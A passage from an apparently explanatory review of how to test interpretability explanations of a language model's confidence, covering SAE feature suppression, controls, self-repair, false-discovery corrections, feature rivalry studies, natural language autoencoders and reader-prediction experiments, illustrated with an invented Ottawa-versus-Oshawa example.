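Here v is the new strength, c is the midpoint between the strengths on the two prompts, and Δ is the partner's strength minus the original. A dose λ of +1 leaves the strength unchanged, −1 swaps in the partner's strength, and 0 sets it to the midpoint. If "capital city" has a strength of 2.0 on the Canada question and 4.0 on the clearer wording, setting it to zero is a dose of 2(3 − 0) / 2 = 3. That moves the strength away from its value on the clearer wording and well outside the range between the two prompts. The sound-alike is inactive on the clearer wording, so zeroing and swapping are the same for that feature.

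In the first of two controls, the researcher repeats the suppression with perhaps a hundred other features, one at a time. These features were active on the same prompt, about as strongly as the sound-alike, and are active about as often in ordinary text. If twenty of these suppressions also increase Ottawa's lead by 0.75, the original result is weak evidence that sound affected the lead.

The second control is to run the SAE without changing any features. It is essential when the researcher replaces the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction, because the reconstruction discards the remainder. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a reconstruction that includes the feature with one that omits it. Comparing the reconstruction that omits the feature with the original vector would have mixed the feature's effect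 with the SAE's errors.

The formula for x′ keeps the remainder, so x′ equals x when no features are changed, and a control that changes nothing can't fail. It's still worth running the model once on the SAE's reconstruction without the remainder. If that moves the log-odds from 0.40 to −0.30, the remainder contains a good part of what the researcher is trying to explain.

### How much of the effect the features explain

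A prediction can come true and still account for only a small part of the lost confidence. Marks and colleagues measure the share that a set of features explains:

share explained = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

M is the whole model and C is the chosen set of features. Marks and colleagues measure the outcome m(C) with everything outside C set to its average, and m(∅) with everything set to its average. If C reproduces a share of the whole model's effect close to 1, the features are sufficient, which means they can produce the effect without the rest. Marks and colleagues call this share "faithfulness", a narrower meaning than the usual one.

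To test completeness, the researcher computes the same share for everything except the chosen features. A result close to 0 means that the rest of the model can't produce the effect without them.

A version for the Ottawa example compares the Canada question, where the log-odds are 0.40, with the clearer wording, where they are 4.0. Suppose both named features have their usual strengths on the clearer wording. Swapping those two strengths into the Canada question should raise its log-odds to 2.35, which would close (2.35 − 0.40) / (4.0 − 0.40), or 54%, of the gap. If the effects add up, swapping in everything else should close the other 46%. So even if every prediction in the table came true, the two features would explain only about half of the gap. If the two shares came to well over 100%, either group could produce some of the same increase without the other.

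Marks and colleagues tested their method on Pythia-70M, a very small model, which had to choose between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 nodes (features and SAE error terms) explained most of its performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The circuits also did well on completeness, since removing a few of their nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task.

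However, leaving out the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and *RelP* (2025) reports the same result from a later repeat of the tests. Circuits that explain more of the performance also tend to be harder to read. The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand had 86 nodes and explained only 21% of the performance.

They also tested whether people's interpretations of features were good enough to act on. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could use gender to guess the profession. Of the 67 features behind its decisions, they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and suppressed them. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The classifier's output matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, down from 87.4% and close to chance. This is strong evidence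 for the interpretations as a group, but it doesn't validate any single label.

### When the log-odds reach only 0.50

Suppose the researcher suppresses the sound-alike feature and the log-odds rise from 0.40 to 0.50. This rise of 0.10 is about 13% of the predicted 0.75, and it brings Ottawa's probability to 62% instead of 76%. Suppressing the feature removed a direct push of 0.75 towards Oshawa, so changes later in the model must have restored 0.65 of it.

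Later layers often compensate for a change made earlier in the model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed individual attention layers from a model during factual recall and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the probability of the most likely token.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads:

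self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same calculation in log-odds gives 0.10 − 0.75 = −0.65 for the sound-alike feature, which is negative because the feature was lowering Ottawa's log-odds.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, the prediction improved after they removed a useful head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation, because removing a head usually makes the divisor s smaller. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

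Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal in those neurons by different doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict:

contribution = constant + γλ

For 52 of the directions, γ was reliably negative. These directions, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, opposed the verdict when the signal was strong and opposed it less as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On this account, the counterweights were already active and their opposition shrank with the signal, so nothing switched on to repair the damage.

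The evidence is good for this task, but it covers only one kind of question. The researchers also chose the 81 directions because those directions promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. On a task about names, the researchers found the same pattern in seven of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small.

For Ottawa, whether the explanation is correct depends on this distinction. If a counterweight normally cancels most of the sound-alike feature's push, the feature lowered the log-odds by only 0.10 in the original run, so the figure of 0.75 is correct for the direct push but greatly overstates the effect on confidence. If a backup becomes active only once the feature is removed, the feature did lower the log-odds by about 0.75.

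Alternatively, another feature may carry the same information, and a later layer may use it to rebuild the signal. Komanduri and colleagues steered ten layers at once partly to prevent this. The SAE may also have split the concept across several features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes features that write almost the same direction but activate in different contexts. If that happens here, the feature to suppress might depend on how the question is worded.

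Third, the intervention may have put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such states after three common kinds of intervention, including replacing a vector with an SAE's reconstruction. Swaps can cause them too, because two strengths that are each normal may never occur together.

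Some of these abnormal states are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others give false results. Grant and colleagues built a small network with a hidden unit that is never active on its ordinary inputs. Adding the average difference between two classes to an input changed the network's decision, as a researcher would expect if that difference were the mechanism. But for one of the inputs, the change depended entirely on the normally inactive unit. An abnormal state can therefore produce misleading evidence for an explanation as well as against it.

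To check for this, the researcher can measure how far the changed vector is from ordinary ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

where a is the changed vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of vectors from unmodified runs. The library flags distances above 2 by default. Typical distances grow with the number of dimensions, so a safer limit is one that 99% of vectors from new, unmodified runs stay below.

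Suppressing the sound-alike in steps helps to separate the causes. In these invented figures, the feature's strength falls from 5.0 to 0. The last column also suppresses similar features in later layers:

| What happens | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0, similar features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction holds | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Counterweight | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
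| Signal rebuilt | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| Backup or abnormal state | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A backup and an abnormal state look the same in the table, so the researcher also needs the distance check. An abnormal state is less likely for the sound-alike feature, because its strength is normally zero on questions about capitals.

To find a counterweight, the researcher can hold all the later components at their original outputs, then release them one at a time and see which ones bring the log-odds back down. Holding all of them doesn't test anything by itself, because the log-odds must then reach about 1.15.

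The remaining possibility is that the explanation is wrong, which is likely if random features of similar strength also raise the log-odds by 0.10, or if Ottawa's lead over Toronto grows by the same amount.

A feature's effect can vary with context, though overlooking this is a milder error. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features in many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and found that few of them changed the logits in one consistent direction. Features involved in recalling a city's country were more regular than features for copying or following rules, but their effects still usually spanned several directions. If a prediction includes effects through later layers, the researcher should estimate those effects on the Canada question itself.

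### Suppressing features for uncertainty and error

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (April 2026) reports the largest suppression experiment on confidence. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B thousands of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and measured the entropy over the four options. They labelled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest "uncertain", and left out the rest. They then split each set by whether the answer was correct, which gave four groups.

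They then looked for SAE features that were more active in one group than in another. A "pure uncertainty" feature was significantly more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones. A "pure incorrectness" feature was more active on confident incorrect answers than on confident correct ones. "Confounded" features passed both tests. Neither test used uncertain incorrect answers.

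The categories depend heavily on where the researchers drew the line between confident and uncertain. The table gives the number of features in each category and the share that stayed there when they divided all the questions at the median entropy:

| Category | Llama: found | Llama: stayed | Gemma: found | Gemma: stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 38.7% | 7,766 | 61.1% |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 7.5% | 3,778 | 16.4% |
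| Confounded | 102 | 90.2% | 934 | 63.1% |

Most of the pure incorrectness features counted as confounded under the looser division. The label "pure" therefore depends on two tests at a particular threshold, and the features may also respond to something else, such as difficult questions.

To find out what the features do, the researchers suppressed up to five per layer from each category, one at a time, at the last token before the answer. Suppressing pure incorrectness features changed average accuracy by only −0.03 percentage points in Llama and −0.01 in Gemma. The researchers conclude that these features track errors without causing them. Another possible explanation is that some of the features are unrelated to errors and were selected by chance, since the study tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests.

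Pure uncertainty features had much larger effects. The worst single suppression lowered accuracy by 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma, both in late layers. But in Llama, suppressing 63 of the 160 tested features at once reduced the entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy, so the study's description of the whole category as "functionally essential" is too strong.

For the confounded features, the researchers used half the questions to select those whose suppression reduced entropy without reducing accuracy. They then suppressed all the selected features together on the other half. The control was the same number of random active features in each layer, selected in the same way:

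| Model | Features suppressed | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama | Random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Llama | 55 confounded | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma | None | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma | Random | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma | 39 confounded | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The effect on entropy is large and clearly different from that of random features. The control matched the number of features per layer but not their strengths, so part of the difference could be because the confounded features changed the vector more. The researchers also ran the SAE without suppressing anything and found no change. That result was guaranteed, because they added only the difference between two reconstructions to the original vector, and that difference is zero when nothing is suppressed.

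The same features also reduced entropy and slightly raised accuracy on two other sets of questions, so the effect isn't specific to MMLU.

The suppression probably did not make Llama's confidence more accurate. The resulting entropy of 0.205 is about that of a 95 to 5 split, but the model was right only 63% of the time, so it was probably far too confident. When the researchers selected features only for reducing entropy, accuracy fell by 10.8 points because probability moved to wrong answers.

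The study covers only part of an explanation like the one for Ottawa. It sorts features by when they are active and measures what happens without them, but it doesn't identify which concepts they represent or which answers they make more likely.

### Are uncertainty and correctness separate inside the model?

The researchers interpret their results as evidence that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside a model. A year earlier, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *SCIURus* that a model's uncertainty comes from the same parts of the network as its answers, which seems to contradict this interpretation.

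They studied eight models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled 32 answers to every question and trained a probe on the last layer's vector to predict the share of correct answers. They treated the probe's output as the model's confidence. Then they changed the model and checked whether its confidence and accuracy changed together.

In one experiment, researchers erased the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", from the input and restored the original internal vectors one location at a time. Locations that brought back the right answer tended to bring back the confidence too. The two effects matched more closely than expected by chance on 403 of 414 questions. In another experiment, the researchers removed whole attention or feed-forward layers. The layers that mattered for accuracy also tended to matter for confidence in 36 of 38 combinations of model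 and dataset, although the relationship was often loose (median R² of 0.33).

These findings are compatible with the feature results, mainly because the two studies worked at different scales. Removing a layer removes thousands of features, including both uncertainty features and answer features, so two functions can depend on the same layer while using different features within it. Teplica and colleagues also note that removing an early or late feed-forward layer can damage the model's language in general, which would lower accuracy and could disturb the probe for reasons unrelated to the question.

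The studies also measure uncertainty differently, one by entropy and the other by a probe that predicts whether the answer will be right. Such a probe probably depends on the parts of the model that produce the answer.

The two studies agree on one point. If suppressing a single "pure uncertainty" feature can lower accuracy by ten points, that feature is involved in both answering the question and uncertainty about it. The features differ in when they are active, but this doesn't make uncertainty a separate system. A direct test would suppress the uncertainty features one at a time and record both the accuracy and the probe's confidence. If the confidence changed and the accuracy didn't, that would be evidence against shared circuits at the level of features.

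### Why a fragile answer doesn't identify the confusion

Komanduri and colleagues pushed the model until its answer changed, rather than suppressing named features. Their "causal robustness margin" is the smallest push that changes the meaning of the answer.

To choose a direction for the intervention, they apply the Jacobian lens to each of the last ten layers, just before the answer, and take the token that ranks first in the most layers. They then push the vector h in all ten layers along that token's direction v:

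h′ = h + α (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v

The margin is the smallest α, positive or negative, that changes the model's answer. The tested sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.50, where 0.50 means a push half as long as the vector.

Right answers had larger average margins than wrong ones in every model and dataset. For Llama on trivia questions, the averages were 0.151 and 0.047. The AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.56 for Gemma on medical questions to 0.75 for Qwen on trivia. Adding the margin can also improve measures based on the model's output. Combining it with agreement between samples raised Gemma's AUROC on trivia from 0.653 to 0.752, but combining it with token entropy lowered Llama's on medical questions from 0.753 to 0.736.

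A training experiment gives some evidence that the margin reflects knowledge. After Komanduri and colleagues trained Llama on facts about selected subjects, its accuracy on them rose from 11.1% to 55.4%. Llama's average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072 on the questions it had learned to answer. But Qwen's average margin rose almost as much for subjects left out of the training (0.016) as for those included (0.018), so training can increase the margin without adding the relevant knowledge.

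For Ottawa, a small margin would confirm that the answer was close to changing, but the log-odds of 0.40 are already evidence of that. The margin wouldn't show whether the log-odds were low because "capital city" was weak or because the sound-alike was strong. If a push lowers Ottawa's log-odds over Oshawa by 0.1 for every 0.01 of α, Ottawa loses its lead at an α of 0.04 in both cases. The direction of the push doesn't distinguish them either, because it comes from whichever token the model seems most ready to output, which may be "Ottawa" itself.

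The new answer may still be wrong, and it may not be the closest competitor. When Komanduri and colleagues changed the features just enough to change wrong answers, fewer than a quarter became correct on any of the four open-ended datasets. The share was higher, at 19–52%, on the multiple-choice medical questions, where a model has few other answers to choose from.

Measuring a version of the margin separately for each suspected concept could help a researcher identify a confusion. They would push against the sound-alike feature and, separately, towards "capital city", compare how large each push must be to restore a confident answer, and repeat both with random directions of the same length. They should also record which city gains or loses probability at each step. This would bring the margin closer to the feature rivalry study, which looks for competition between particular features.

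## Test it on new questions and against simpler predictors

Suppose the researcher suppresses the sound-alike feature, and Ottawa's log-odds over Oshawa rise from 0.40 to 1.15 as predicted. This is good evidence about the Canada question. But the researcher chose the feature from a dictionary of thousands after looking at that question. With that many features, one will probably fit almost any explanation of a single answer. If the label is right, a feature for names that sound like Oshawa should also lower confidence on other questions where such a name is a competing answer, and have no effect where there is no such name.

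### How to run a held-out test

A held-out test uses questions that played no part in building the explanation. Guo and colleagues did this for eleven tasks, including country capitals, using 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure their effects. In a further comparison, they selected up to ten features per task on one set of prompts and removed them on another. Features selected by gradient had larger average effects than those selected by correlation for every model and task.

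For an explanation of confidence, the researcher should fix the features, layer, token position and usual strengths in advance, together with a rule for combining them:

predicted log-odds = typical log-odds − Σ (usual strength − strength here) × projection

Suppose the typical log-odds are 2.35. On a new question, "capital city" has a strength of 3.0 instead of its usual 4.0, and a sound-alike feature that is normally inactive has a strength of 2.0. With the projections from the Ottawa example, the predicted log-odds are 2.35 − 0.60 − 0.30 = 1.45, or 81% confidence. The researcher repeats this for each candidate city and picks the one with the smallest predicted gap as the rival.

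As in the suppression test, the strengths have to come from an earlier layer, because a rule that used the final vector would only repeat the output. The researcher estimates the projections using interventions on the first set of questions.

The rule also needs competition from simpler predictors. Output probability can't be one of them here, because it is what the rule is trying to predict. Better candidates are the size of the country's other cities and the similarity of their names' spelling. In these invented results, the researcher has tested each predictor on 200 new questions:

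| Predictor | AUROC for finding uncertain questions | Actual rival named |
|---|---|---|
| City size | 0.66 | 52% |
| Similar spelling | 0.58 | 21% |
| City size and spelling | 0.69 | 55% |
| Features | 0.71 | 57% |
| Features, city size and spelling | 0.72 | 58% |

The features predict the model's confidence better than either simple predictor alone, but hardly better than the two together. The feature explanation could still be true, because the model may use the features to represent fame and spelling. But the test would give little reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that the model confuses capitals with big cities that have similar names.

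To separate the effect of similar-sounding names from the effect of fame, the researcher can change the names and keep the fact the same. For example, the researcher can write a passage about an invented country whose capital is Velmora and whose main port is Tarkun, then ask the model for the capital. A second version is identical except that the port is called Velmira. If similar names cause confusion, the model should be less confident in the second version. Each name should be the capital in half of the passages, in case the model is more likely to answer with some names regardless of what the passage says.

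The passage tests how the model reads a fact, and recalling one may work differently. To test recall, the researcher can use a city with two names, such as Yangon, the former capital of Myanmar, which is also called Rangoon. Each name can be offered in turn as the alternative to Naypyidaw, the present capital.

New questions of the same type are still an easy test, because a rule that passes them can fail badly on other types. In *The Confidence Manifold*, linear probes trained to recognise correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had an average AUROC of between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. On a fourth dataset they did worse than guessing, although probes trained on that dataset reached 0.99, so the information was present but in a different direction. Training on several datasets at once raised the average to between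 0.73 and 0.91 in models with at least a billion parameters. A rule about country capitals should therefore also be tested on questions about state capitals and birthplaces before anyone calls it general.

### Some features fit by chance

If a researcher tests all 24,576 features of GPT-2's SAE at the 5% level, about 1,229 will pass even if none is related to confidence. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of about two in a million. *The Confidence Manifold* used this correction and found 307 features associated with correctness.

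Bonferroni guards against even one false discovery, which can mean missing many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Guo and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false discoveries instead. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which:

p(k) ≤ k q / m

It then keeps the first k features. With q set at 0.1, at most about a tenth of the selected features should be false discoveries on average, provided the tests don't depend on each other in certain ways.

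SAE features are often correlated with one another, which complicates such tests. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, dealt with this by building a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. A classifier then receives the real features and the knockoffs together, and each feature gets a score:

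W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

A useless feature is as likely to rank below its knockoff as above it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive scores are due to chance. The method uses this estimate to set its threshold.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the outcome. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed at a target of 10% false discoveries. The test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, because the classifier may use only one of two features that carry the same information. The guarantee also assumes that activations follow a bell curve, which poorly describes features that are usually at zero. Testing only the 512 most active of 32,768 features would also exclude one as rare as GPT-2's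 capital-city feature.

None of these corrections shows that a feature affects the output. Guo and colleagues took features that had passed a corrected test and compared ways to identify the one with the largest effect when they steered the model. The gradient identified it in 16 of 28 cases, the original test statistic in 3, and the weight from a linear probe in 1.

Choosing the features that are easiest to understand doesn't solve the problem either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how interpretable their features were with how well they steered the model. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. They then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering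 improved, but the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. So a feature with a clear label like "capital city" may be no better a guide to confidence than one that nobody can label.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, since even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes testing each finding against a specific alternative explanation. In the Ottawa example, one alternative is that the model favours large cities.

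A held-out test avoids much of the multiple-comparisons problem. A researcher who names two features in advance and tests only those on new questions has to correct for two tests instead of 24,576.

### The feature rivalry study

*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, from May 2026, is the most direct attempt to link uncertainty to competition between features. It tested Gemma 2 2B on PopQA, a collection of short factual questions. The study sampled 20 answers to each question and computed the entropy of their first words, scaled from 0 to 1. It labeled 200 questions with entropy above 0.7 as uncertain and 200 with entropy below 0.5 as certain.

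It then measured the strengths of SAE features at the last token of each question, in every second layer. It sampled 300 features at each of these layers from those active often enough, and computed the correlation between the strengths of every pair across questions. Two features are rivals if one tends to be strong when the other is weak. The rivalry score for a layer is the 5th percentile of these correlations, so a more negative score means more rivalry.

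Rivalry was significantly stronger on the uncertain questions at only two of the thirteen layers, 0 and 12. The p-values were tiny (5.3 × 10⁻²⁶ at layer 0), but the evidence is weaker than they suggest because the correlations are far from independent. The 300 features form 44,850 pairs, and each feature belongs to 299 of them.

A negative correlation can also arise without competition. A feature for questions about birthplaces and one for questions about authors will be negatively correlated because they are active on different questions. PopQA contains both kinds, and splitting it by entropy may leave a different mixture in each half. This could explain the result at layer 0 in particular. Before any attention, the vector depends only on the last token, which is too little information to make the model unsure of an answer, yet the study describes the result as uncertainty already present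 at that stage.

The second experiment steered the model by adding the difference between two rival features' directions to the model's vector. Across 20 rival pairs, each tested on 50 uncertain questions, this changed the output on 20% of questions on average, compared with 14% for a random direction. The feature difference had the larger effect for 15 of the 20 pairs, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time if the pairs were independent. Its advantage weakened when the added vector was much larger.

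This is modest evidence that these directions matter more than random ones. But the steering was done at layer 10, chosen because it had the largest gap in rivalry scores, and the first experiment had found no significant difference there between certain and uncertain questions. Any change in the text also counted as a change in output, so the result doesn't show that the model switched from one competing answer to another.

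The study identifies the features only by number, which is its worst gap for someone trying to explain a confidence of 60%. It gives no indication of what features 10740 and 2786, the pair with the strongest effect, represent. They might be two cities, or a plural noun and a comma.

The third experiment tested whether feature directions could predict which answers were correct. A correlation across questions can't be computed for a single question, so the study instead took the 50 most active features on each question and computed how closely their directions aligned. The 5th percentile of those similarities was the question's score. This score had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top token.

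The study describes this score as a proxy, and it is a distant one. It measures whether active features point in opposite directions, while the original score measures whether features tend to be active on different questions. Two features at right angles can still compete if a later layer uses one to favour Ottawa and the other to favour Oshawa. The 0.689 is therefore weak evidence for or against rivalry. Leaving out questions of middling entropy probably also raised both AUROCs above what they would be on ordinary questions. The study didn't combine the two scores, so we don't know whether using rivalry with output probability predicts better than output probability alone.

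### What single features can't explain

*The Confidence Manifold* reports that each GPT-2 feature on its own explained less than 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained more than 35%. This is a problem for short explanations in general. The features associated with errors tended to respond to hedging and abstract concepts, while those associated with correct answers responded to names, numbers and specific facts.

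The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one feature against a probe that can use the entire vector. Ten features that each explained 4% could together explain 40% if they were unrelated. A fairer test would add features one at a time and record how many it takes to match the probe.

The same study found that, in all eleven models it tested, a probe predicted correctness best when limited to between two and eight dimensions of the vector, and did worse when given more. But a dimension isn't a concept. Each one can be a mixture of hundreds of features, and the study couldn't determine what any of them represents. A short explanation that names two concepts is therefore not enough to predict correctness, even though two numbers may be.

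The researcher should therefore report how much of the log-odds the named features leave unexplained on both the original question and new ones. If the two features account for half of the lost confidence about Canada but only a tenth on average elsewhere, the short explanation describes the model's confidence about Canada well but its confidence in general poorly.

Failing to predict correctness doesn't refute an explanation of confidence. On TruthfulQA, the entropy of the model's output had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.52 for separating right answers from wrong ones in the four models compared, while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. Models are often confident about the misconceptions in that dataset, so a perfect explanation of their entropy would also score about 0.51. An explanation that scored 0.90 would have to use information that the output doesn't reflect.

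The Ottawa explanation should therefore predict the log-odds. If the features predict that the model will give Sydney a 97% probability of being the capital of Australia, and it does, the explanation passes even though the answer is wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* also found that probes had little or no advantage over output probability on ordinary questions, so whether internal signals look impressive can depend on the dataset.

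### Explanations written by a model

These measurements take time, and language models can now describe internal vectors in plain sentences. Each of the two main ways to train models to do this has its own checks.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of existing interpretability methods as correct answers. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to describe the original model's SAE features, then tested it on 1,550 features left out of the training. A language model scored the descriptions at 76 out of 100 for similarity to existing labels, compared with 59 for copying the label of the most similar training feature.

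They also trained models to predict the results of experiments. In one, the researchers replaced internal vectors on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with vectors from "Rome is the capital of". In the other, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. The explainer had to predict whether Qwen3 8B's answer would change, and to what. The table shows how often it got both parts exactly right:

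| Experiment | Trained copy of Qwen3 8B | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping internal vectors | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Removing a hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

These are real tests of the explainer's predictions because the researchers could run each experiment. The first task is a weaker test because, as with *SAEVerbalizer*, the existing labels may be wrong. The explainers also predict only the model's most likely answer. Suppressing the sound-alike feature should raise the model's confidence in Ottawa from 60% to 76%, but Ottawa is the most likely answer either way, so an explainer could correctly predict "no change" and miss the effect.

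The second approach needs no labels. A natural language autoencoder has one model that describes an internal vector in words and another that rebuilds the vector from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the pair together at Anthropic and measured how much of the vector survived:

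share recovered = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − mean‖²

Here h is the original vector and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. These scores don't prove that the descriptions are true, because a false statement could still help the second model rebuild the vector. When the researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions, deleting true ones hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking any single claim.

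The researchers therefore used other checks. They checked whether the descriptions contained facts that the vector was already known to reflect, such as a user's occupation. They also edited a description, turned the original and edited versions back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", changing the rabbit to a mouse in the description made it end with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

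One of their cases resembles the competition between Ottawa and Oshawa. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, but it still reported 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". The agreement between the two methods is more convincing than the descriptions alone.

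The main weakness is that the descriptions often mention things that aren't in the text, although broad themes and claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the method on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus and found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. A different training objective limited the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, and found that long training can harm performance on some tests of whether the descriptions reveal what a model is hiding.

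A sentence such as "the model is torn between two similar Ontario names" is a good hypothesis, but it doesn't quantify any contribution to the log-odds. It has to pass the same test on held-out questions as an explanation built from features.

### Does the explanation help a reader?

An explanation can be accurate and still be no use to the person reading it. Researchers test for this by asking people to predict what the model will do on a related question, with and without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses the standard measure:

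gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

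A gain of two points over about 700 predictions could easily be chance. The gain also varied with the follow-up question. Accuracy rose by six points when the question included extra background facts and fell by two when GPT-3.5 had written it. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. The large rise in confidence is worrying for explanations like the one for Ottawa, because a neat story about similar names could make readers surer of their predictions without making those predictions more accurate.

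Larger studies usually replace the people with language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that self-explanations help other models predict behaviour, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model to stand in for human readers. But Hong and Roth's automated judge agreed with their volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. The judge's gains also shrank from about 30 points to 15 when they used a stronger one, which could already predict more without help. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a language model can predict correctly without using the explanation.

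These studies used explanations of answers, not of confidence. The closest test for uncertainty is the fact-checking study by Sun and colleagues, in which 12 people rated explanations of why a model was unsure. All of them saw the model's numerical certainty next to the explanations, but they didn't have to predict anything. None of these experiments compares readers given a feature-based explanation with readers given only the probability.

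Such an experiment would be simple to run. One group sees the Canada question, the answer Ottawa and the model's confidence of 60%. A second group also sees the explanation about similar names, while a third sees, in its place, an equally fluent explanation taken from a different question. Everyone then predicts the model's confidence on new versions of the question, and the researcher compares the groups' average errors. If the third group does as well as the second, the content of the explanation didn't help.

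The new versions should include some where common sense and the explanation disagree. If the choice is between Ottawa and Toronto, most people would expect the model to be less confident, because Toronto is far better known than Oshawa. The explanation predicts more confidence, because Toronto doesn't sound like Oshawa. In the invented example, the model's confidence in Ottawa would rise from 60% to 95%.
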